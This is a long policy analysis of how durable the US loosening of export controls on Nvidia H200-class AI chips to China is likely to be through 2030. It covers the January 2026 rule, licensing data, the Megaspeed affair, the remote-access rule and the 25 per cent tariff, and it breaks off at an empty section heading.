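# How long loosened US chip export policy toward China will last: H200 access through 2030

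## What H200-level access means and what would end it

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls, aimed mainly at China, to advanced AI chips, the processors used to train AI models and run them for users (inference). In January 2026 the US government loosened the policy for chips about as capable as Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor released in 2024, including AMD's MI325X. Licence applications for these chips had been almost certain to fail, but now have some chance of approval.

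Whether that opening lasts until the end of 2030 depends on US officials, Congress and the Chinese government. It also depends on what counts as access, since formal permission has turned out to be very different from having working chips in Chinese data centres.

### Who decides

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress authority to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Since 1949 Congress has passed four general statutes that delegate part of that authority to the executive, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). These statutes cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The current one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), passed as part of that year's defence policy bill. It allows the executive to list controlled items, require licences for them and forbid unlicensed shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an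 agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications together with other reviewing agencies.

ECRA also lets BIS issue a final rule without first publishing a draft and taking public comments, a step that slows most federal agencies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for the H200, took effect on 15 January, two days after BIS filed it. This administration or a later one could reverse it just as quickly. Congress could also pass a statute narrowing the authority it delegated, though the president may veto it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (4 December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had cleared three chip-control bills for the annual defence bill.

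### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS justified its October 2022 chip controls, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by citing China's defence modernisation, particularly its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian technology to military development. That first rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with basically the same silicon but slower links, and these were legal to sell. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the entry for such chips, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the change as a simplification of the control paragraphs. By January 2025, raw speed alone was enough to bring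 a chip under control, and slower chips could qualify if they packed enough computing into a small area, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was much weaker.

### The scale that US rules use

US rules sort chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

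where MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of 2. Multiplying by b corrects for precision, because a chip can usually go twice as fast on numbers half as long.

The H200's published TPP of 15,840 is easy to check. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives 15,832, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. If a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value counts.

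The table places the H200 between the H20 and Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the figures for the H20 and H200. The others are converted from the 16-bit speed of the B200 in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the 3.54 ratio between the B300 and the H200 in Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the estimate in Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell, would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The last column is based on The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

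| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H200 | Open to a licence for China, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,840 | 1 | Yes |
| *Ceiling in the January 2026 rule* | *21,000* | *1.3* | |
| B30A (Blackwell) | over 28,000 | 1.8 | No |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 2.3 | No |
| B300 (Blackwell) | about 56,000 | 3.5 | No |

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H100 and H200 have the same score, although the H200 has far more memory and moves data in and out of it faster, which matters a good deal for inference. The January 2026 rule therefore also caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, above the H200's 4,800.

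The B300's score also depends on 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot do. In late 2025, Khan and colleagues knew of no company that was training large models that way. In 8-bit arithmetic, the best Blackwell chips outperform the H200 by a factor closer to 2.5 than 3.5.

### Denial and case-by-case review

An exporter needs a license to ship a chip on the control list, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of chip and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is an exceptional reason to approve it. Loveless writes in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that, in practice, BIS rejected most applications automatically. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application against stated conditions, which here cover matters such as supply to US customers, the identity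 of the users and independent testing.

In January 2026, BIS made a fairly narrow change to how it reviews licence applications. It kept the licence requirement, and it kept the presumption of denial for chips above the ceiling, re-exports to China from third countries, and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Applications that include neither the required certification nor a promise to supply it before export also face that presumption. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

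Case-by-case review has not meant routine approval. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (summarised in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). The totals do not separate refused applications from pending ones.

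### Four things "access" could mean

Someone who predicts that access will persist to 2030 might mean that the rule will still stand, that BIS will still be issuing licences under it, that companies will be shipping chips, or that the chips will be running in China. In late November 2026 these four did not move together, although they sound like stages of one process and would have done so if the trade ran more smoothly.

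The rule remained in force, and the Commerce Department, responding to the committee's disclosure, said its H200 licensing was based on that rule, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. There were many licences, but Nvidia had stopped shipping, and the committee's records list even large approved orders, such as 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

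A Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Even if all ten Chinese companies with US approval had received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000, roughly a ninth of the number licensed by May. Shipped chips and running chips need separate entries because the chips in Hong Kong had travelled most of the way to the mainland but were not being used for training there.

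US rules therefore allowed sales of H200-level chips to China to be licensed, and licences had been granted, but no chips were currently being shipped and only a few were in use there. *Legal access* exists as long as US rules allow such sales to be licensed, whether or not any chips are shipped. *Delivered access* exists when licensed chips have arrived and are running in mainland China. Delivered access requires legal access at least at the time of shipment, so new deliveries can never be more probable than legal access, and judging by the 2026 record they are much less probable. Neither term covers smuggled chips or remote access, in which a Chinese company uses restricted chips in a data centre outside China. BIS issued a separate interim rule against remote access on 16 November 2026.

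A *reversal* is a US government action that ends legal access. BIS could restore the presumption of denial, or revoke the licences it has granted and stop granting new ones. Congress could also ban the sales. Chinese import restrictions and Nvidia's commercial decisions don't count as reversals, though either may keep chips out of China more effectively than a new US rule.

BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name another, which counts as an interruption of access. It is harder to classify a case in which BIS leaves the rule in place but approves nothing for years. Legal access would survive under the definition above, even though exporters would be getting no licenses. Any probability of "access in 2030" therefore needs to come with a statement, made in advance, of how that outcome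 would count.

### A fixed ceiling loses value

The January 2026 rule sets a fixed ceiling of 21,000 TPP, while chips keep getting faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62 per cent a year. At the end of 2025, the best Nvidia chip had 3.5 times the TPP of the H200. If the trend holds, that ratio will grow to about 9 by the end of 2027 and about 40 by the end of 2030. A chip exactly at the ceiling would then have about a thirtieth of the TPP of the best chip available to US buyers. This extrapolates over five years, and the trend could easily change, but even at half the growth rate the H200 would be far behind the best chip by the end of 2030.

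Comparing single chips overstates the loss, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Computing per dollar is the better measure. Khan and colleagues estimate that the H200 offers 70 per cent of the B300's 8-bit training performance per dollar, so a Chinese developer could match a US training cluster for about 50 per cent more money. If developers learn to train in 4-bit arithmetic, the 70 per cent falls to 20. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the yearly gain in 16-bit performance per dollar at 41 per cent. If that rate held to the end of 2030 and the H200's price stayed the same, the Chinese developer would pay roughly eight times as much as the US one. The H200's price would presumably fall, which would narrow the gap. But weaker chips also need more electricity and floor space, and these would not get cheaper in the same way.

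For inference, the H200's disadvantage depends on how fast each user receives text. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 B300 vs H200* compares the two chips running a well-known Chinese model. When each user received 50 tokens (fragments of text) per second, the B300 produced 5,852 tokens per second against the H200's 1,591, at about half the cost per token. At 128 tokens per second per user, the H200 was cheaper. Old chips can remain worth using for some kinds of work long after they have dropped out of frontier training, where Khan and colleagues estimate that recent generations have lasted about four years. By the end of 2030, the H200 will have been out for more than six years.

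The H200's value to Chinese buyers also depends on what they can get at home. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's. Khan and colleagues read Huawei's published plans as showing no chip that competes with the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say the gap is narrowing. They have an incentive to say so, but the direction is plausible. Even so, China will still have uses for the H200 once it is dated, mainly because it is so short of domestic chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would drop to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

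The rule also caps exports of a given chip to China at half of what its maker has shipped to US customers, so the H200 allowance stops growing once US buyers move on to newer generations. Khawam put the total allowed under this cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, close to the 879,000 that the Commerce Department had already licensed by May 2026.

BIS could raise the ceiling. In the agency's announcement of the January change, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended it by saying that controls should evolve with technology, and the same reasoning would support a higher ceiling in 2028. But raising it would require a new decision, which would have its own opponents. Without that decision, the January 2026 rule could remain in force through 2030 and by then permit the sale of chips that few developers would choose for training a leading model.

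## How often the policy has changed since April 2025

The Trump administration made seven changes to chip policy between April 2025 and November 2026, including the January 2026 rule, and none needed a vote in Congress. One, a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, lasted about three months. At that pace the H200 policy looks unlikely to survive until 2030, although the number of changes is a poor guide on its own because the administration treated direct sales to China differently from other routes to US chips.

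### What an administration can do alone

BIS can act fastest by sending a company a letter to inform it that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement applies as soon as the company learns of it, without BIS publishing anything first, and binds only the company that receives the letter. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS can similarly impose a licence requirement by informing a party that certain chips risk ending up in a restricted data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

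A rule binds every exporter. It takes only a few days longer because ECRA lets BIS act before taking public comments. BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it applied from 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, two months after exporters had to start complying.

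Those few days cover only the last step, and officials can take far longer to agree on a rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It issued a replacement about eighteen months later, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. In the meantime BIS left the old rule formally in place but did not enforce it.

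BIS can also suspend a rule. In September 2025 it extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and about six weeks later it suspended the change for a year. In November 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the US-China tariff truce expires.

BIS's regulations also let it suspend or revoke existing licences without notice. In May 2024 it revoked some licences for sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Revocation blocks chips that have not yet shipped but does not recover those already delivered, so it would hurt most when a large order was still waiting to ship.

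Each addition to the Entity List restricts sales to one customer. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to add. Exporters then need a licence to send the listed company anything that US export rules cover, and BIS normally refuses. Goods already on their way may still get through. BIS allowed 30 days for them in the November 2026 additions, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS could end most H200 sales by listing the largest approved buyers, without changing the January rule. Legal access would survive because other Chinese companies could still apply, but few chips would be shipped.

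Finally, officials can process applications faster or slower without any public action. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An official in his position could just as easily slow them down. Officials can also negotiate licence conditions privately. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department shared draft conditions with Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants.

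### The seven changes

The table gives durations up to early December 2026. It omits changes in the pace of licensing, which have no official start date, so it probably understates how often policy changed in practice. The triggers are inferences from timing and press reports.

| Date | Change | Instrument | Stated reason | Apparent trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales to China | Letter to Nvidia | Chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers | Debate inherited from the Biden administration | About three months |
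| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Promise to grant licences | Keep Chinese AI dependent on US chips | Nvidia's lobbying and trade talks | Still in force after more than sixteen months |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% of revenue from China chip sales | Informal agreement | A share for the US government | Companies waiting for their licences | Never written into a regulation; 25% for the H200 from December |
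| December 2025 | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Presidential announcement | As in July, plus 25% for the US government | Months of lobbying by Nvidia | Five weeks, until a rule carried it out |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review up to a ceiling above the H200 | Final rule | Controls should evolve with technology | The December decision | Still in force after nearly eleven months |
| 16 November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | Interim final rule | Close a way around existing controls | Megaspeed scandal; pressure from the Treasury | In force since 19 November |
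| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other firms blacklisted | Entity List addition | "Significant risk" of diversion | Criticism that Commerce had acted too slowly | In force since late November |

### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the limits BIS set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Officials were not granting such licences, so the requirement amounted to a ban. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

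In July, three months later, the government promised licences for the same chip after all, having changed its view of who gained from selling it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the US would keep more leverage if Chinese AI systems ran on American chips than if China were pushed into building its own. Officials also linked the H20 to talks over Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over national security controls, but Khawam concludes that this one was using them as a flexible tool of trade policy.

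BIS began issuing H20 licences only in August, around when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. The arrangement had a weak legal basis, because ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

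On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a far bigger concession than the one in July, since the H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. The government's share rose to 25 per cent. The chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect its share as a tariff, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). This avoids calling the payment an export tax, although critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal.

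Trump's announcement did not by itself allow any shipments. The BIS rule took effect 38 days later, with conditions on buyers and volumes that the announcement had left open.

### The crisis of November 2026

The administration did not change the rules on direct sales for the next ten months. The events that ended this period began with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was a major Nvidia customer. The Commerce Department had started investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. No charges had been reported by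 late November 2026.

Estimates of Megaspeed's trade are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg traced at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that the company imported through affiliates by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The Wall Street Journal reported that processors worth about $12 billion may have gone to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). The alleged diversion is far larger than the imports Bloomberg traced, so at least one figure is incomplete or wrong. Megaspeed has said that the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

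On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. China denied that she was a spy. Officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to a CNN report summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

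On 7 November, a second New York Times investigation, this one directly about the H200, found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. On 8 November, Jensen Huang admitted the affair to employees, and Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. Huang resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days.

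Much of the criticism in Washington fell on the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television about the "leakage" of US chips to China. He said several leaders in the administration had long wanted restrictions on Megaspeed, but Commerce "has the pen", meaning that it drafts and issues them. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the New York Times also alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the limits on chip sales. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case. On 17 November the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of commenting on a live investigation. The Department of Justice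 (2026) said this was to correct inaccurate information.

By then BIS had issued the remote-access rule, which it announced on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. This was unusual, because BIS normally writes its own rules. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

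A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS reviews these applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-based company that meets reporting requirements. BIS explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries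 present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

The rule does not restrict direct sales to the mainland. As a result, a data centre in Malaysia needs special permission to rent a Chinese company the equivalent of 1,000 H200s, even though the Commerce Department has approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He also said the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back.

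Six days later it did, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors to reinstate him. Nvidia said senior officials had assured it that his return posed no national security risk. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned of counterintelligence risks in a classified memo in May, according to an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had intervened, and some Republicans also objected.

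BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List on 23 November, the day of the reinstatement. It cited a risk of diversion but did not claim to have proved that any had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which the government had cleared to buy H200s. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that listing Megaspeed would do little, because BIS had left out a designation that extends such restrictions to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, noting that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing has some effect on those chips, because Megaspeed's applications for them now face a presumption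 of denial. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed almost a year and a half before the listing.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of chips, and would continue inspections after delivery. Like the halt in shipments, this was Nvidia's own decision, which it could change without any action by the US government.

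### Bessent's forecast

On 20 November, between the remote-access rule and the Megaspeed listing, an interviewer pointed out to Bessent that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. Bessent replied, "I wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy," according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. He said the administration had already decided that the H200 would be the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could have. He also expected the administration to restrict remote access.

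His view carries some weight because his department had just written the remote-access rule and he had publicly criticised Commerce for moving too slowly, so he was not defending loose controls in general. If the officials who favoured tighter controls had been planning to end direct sales next, he would probably have known, and he could have avoided the question.

Still, he gave no time frame, and he does not make the decision. Asked about his differences with Lutnick, he said that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. Two days later, he also softened his position to support the White House on Jensen Huang's return. His answer is good evidence of what the administration intended in late November 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. The board's statement about Huang had shown that even short-term assurances were unreliable that month.

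### Does frequent change make the H200 rule fragile?

The policy changed seven times in less than twenty months, or about once every three months. The administration abandoned the H20 ban after three months and the affiliates rule after six weeks, and it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. If no chip policy lasts, there is little reason to expect this one to last another four years.

However, some decisions are counted twice in that argument. The August revenue deal set the price of the licences promised in July, and the January rule carried out the December announcement. For direct sales, the administration made three decisions: to ban the H20, to allow it again, and to allow the much more powerful H200. It has not tightened the rules on direct sales since July 2025. The H20 ban, the affiliates rule and the AI Diffusion Rule were all restrictions that did not last long. This is evidence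 that the administration drops restrictions easily, which is nearly the opposite of what someone predicting the end of H200 sales needs to show.

Policy on direct sales has loosened, but not steadily, since both loosening decisions came within six months and nearly eleven months without another followed. The remote-access rule, which tightened a different channel, is also a more serious exception to the loosening than it first appears. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, so Chinese companies rented chips abroad. BIS withdrew this permission within days, and now maintains that its 2023 rule had prohibited the practice all along. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the change could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, although Kress said that other demand would make up for it. The administration's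 willingness to close a market of that size suggests that it could also close the H200 market.

Whether it would do so depends on why it treated direct sales and remote access differently. Sacks's argument for keeping Chinese developers on American chips doesn't explain the difference, because it applies about as well to chips rented in Malaysia as to chips bought in Shanghai. The 25 per cent the government collects on direct sales might explain it, as might the fact that licensing gives BIS some control over who buys. But the most likely explanation is that different people made the decisions. Trump announced the H200 sales himself, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule. If so, direct sales are safe for as long as Trump wants them, and much less safe if he changes his mind or leaves office.

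The rule's survival through November 2026 is weak evidence that it can withstand a crisis. It lasted through a spying scandal, an election defeat for the president's party and an outcry in both parties over who was buying the chips. But Nvidia had stopped shipping and Beijing was blocking large-scale imports, so officials could leave the rule in place without letting many more chips into China. They would have faced a harder choice if tens of thousands of H200s had been arriving every month.

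Seven changes are too few to settle how likely a reversal is. Only one, the H20 ban, clearly withdrew permission for direct sales, and it came right at the start of the period. Starting the count a month later would leave none, so any yearly rate of reversal calculated from this record will be very uncertain. All seven changes also came from one administration, whose term ends in January 2029, almost two years before the end of 2030. The H20 ban does show, however, that a president can end such sales within days and without Congress.

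## From a US licence to a chip running in China

The contract manufacturer TSMC makes H200 chips in Taiwan. Those bound for Chinese data centres are first flown to the United States for customs and testing, then sent to China. The seller needs a US licence to export them, and the buyer needs the Chinese government's permission to import them. The US government has approved far more chips than the Chinese government has.

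The table lists the steps in order and shows which of them could amount to a reversal of US policy.

| Step | Who can stop the chip there | Would that be a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Nvidia or AMD, by not applying | No |
| Licence decision | BIS and the agencies that review applications with it | Only if BIS changes its policy |
| Manufacture | TSMC, or US customers with competing orders | No |
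| Entry into the US | The president, by raising the tariff | No |
| Testing | The laboratory, or BIS by disqualifying it | No |
| Export to China | Nvidia or AMD, or BIS by revoking licences | Only if BIS revokes licences and grants no more |
| Import into the mainland | The Chinese government | No |
| Installation | The buyer, for want of power or space | No |

### What the seller has to certify

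The January rule requires sellers to certify a long list of conditions, several of which protect US customers. The best known caps shipments to China at half of US sales. BIS counts sales from a chip model's first US sale to the date of the application, so the cap does not reset each year. It measures the cap in total processing performance, but every H200 has the same score, so the limit for H200s is effectively a number of chips. Nvidia could send 600,000 H200s to China only if it had already sold 1.2 million to US users.

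Another condition could be much stricter, depending on how officials interpret it. The seller must show that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that the Chinese order will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips meant for US users. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production lines, so in a shortage almost any H200 for China competes for capacity with a Blackwell for a US customer. A strict official could refuse most applications on this ground alone under the current rule. The 879,868 approvals suggest that BIS has been interpreting the condition generously.

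Under the conditions on buyers, Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers, and list any remote users the buyer expects in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company like Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and often publishes its models, from publishing one it had trained on licensed H200s. It is unclear whether BIS means to enforce it that way.

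Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that each shipment matches the specifications in the application. It may test a sample that it picks itself. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, must not be under Chinese control and may earn nothing from the sale except its fee. It must do the testing in US customs territory.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia cannot ship straight from Taiwan (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). It also does not cover transfers within China, so a Chinese buyer cannot easily resell spare H200s there.

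### The 25 per cent tariff

Trump imposed the government's 25 per cent share of sales separately from the January rule, which does not mention it. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25 per cent duty on the value of certain advanced chips imported from 15 January. It exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public agencies and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on imports not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. The government would therefore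 keep $7,500 on a chip that entered at a value of $30,000.

The first of two main legal doubts is that the duty may violate the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. It is formally an import duty, payable when the chip arrives, but the seller pays it only if the chip leaves again, and the chip comes to the United States only because of BIS's licensing rule. A law firm's analysis on JD Supra describes Trump's December announcement as allowing the sales "in exchange for a 25% fee", wording that fits a charge for permission to export. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government collect a harbour tax on exported cargo because the tax depended on the cargo's value, not on the services the exporter used. A challenger could argue the same about this duty. The government could answer that chips made in Taiwan and passing through the United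 States are not the kind of exports the clause protects.

The second doubt is about the proclamation's legal basis, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation identifies the threat as dependence on foreign suppliers, and states that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. But a chip that spends a few days in the country before going to Shanghai does not increase that dependence, and the imports that do are exempt. The administration argues that the exempt imports help to build up the US technology industry. The measure still fits the stated threat poorly, though courts have usually deferred to presidents on section 232.

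The most likely plaintiff would be an importer that had paid the tariff, and the main candidate, Nvidia, spent months lobbying for this arrangement. If a court struck down the tariff, exports would remain legal because the licences don't depend on it, but Trump would lose the payment he demanded in return for the sales and might end them. He can also raise the tariff by proclamation, and a high enough rate would stop the trade even if exports remained legal.

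### Who received licences

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish those for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed disclosure in the statute's history. The records run to 11 May 2026 and show 879,868 approved chips. The following breakdown combines figures from Hindustan Times and from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

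| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Not reported |
| BYD | 4,000 | Not reported |
| All others | about 358,000 | Not reported |

Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 8 per cent of them, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The number 75,000 appears so often that BIS was probably applying a ceiling to each pairing of supplier and buyer rather than singling out Alibaba, which had asked for far more than the ceiling. If BIS kept to such a ceiling, it could allow larger volumes only by approving more buyers, and it did approve more. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker,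 and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to get permission. The total by November was therefore higher than the committee's figure.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received 272,000 of the approvals, or 31 per cent, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026 but withdrew that list, and did not name them again until June, after the approvals. The Pentagon's list also does not block exports by itself. The January rule uses a different test, excluding "military end users" as BIS defines them.

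### Buyers with empty offices

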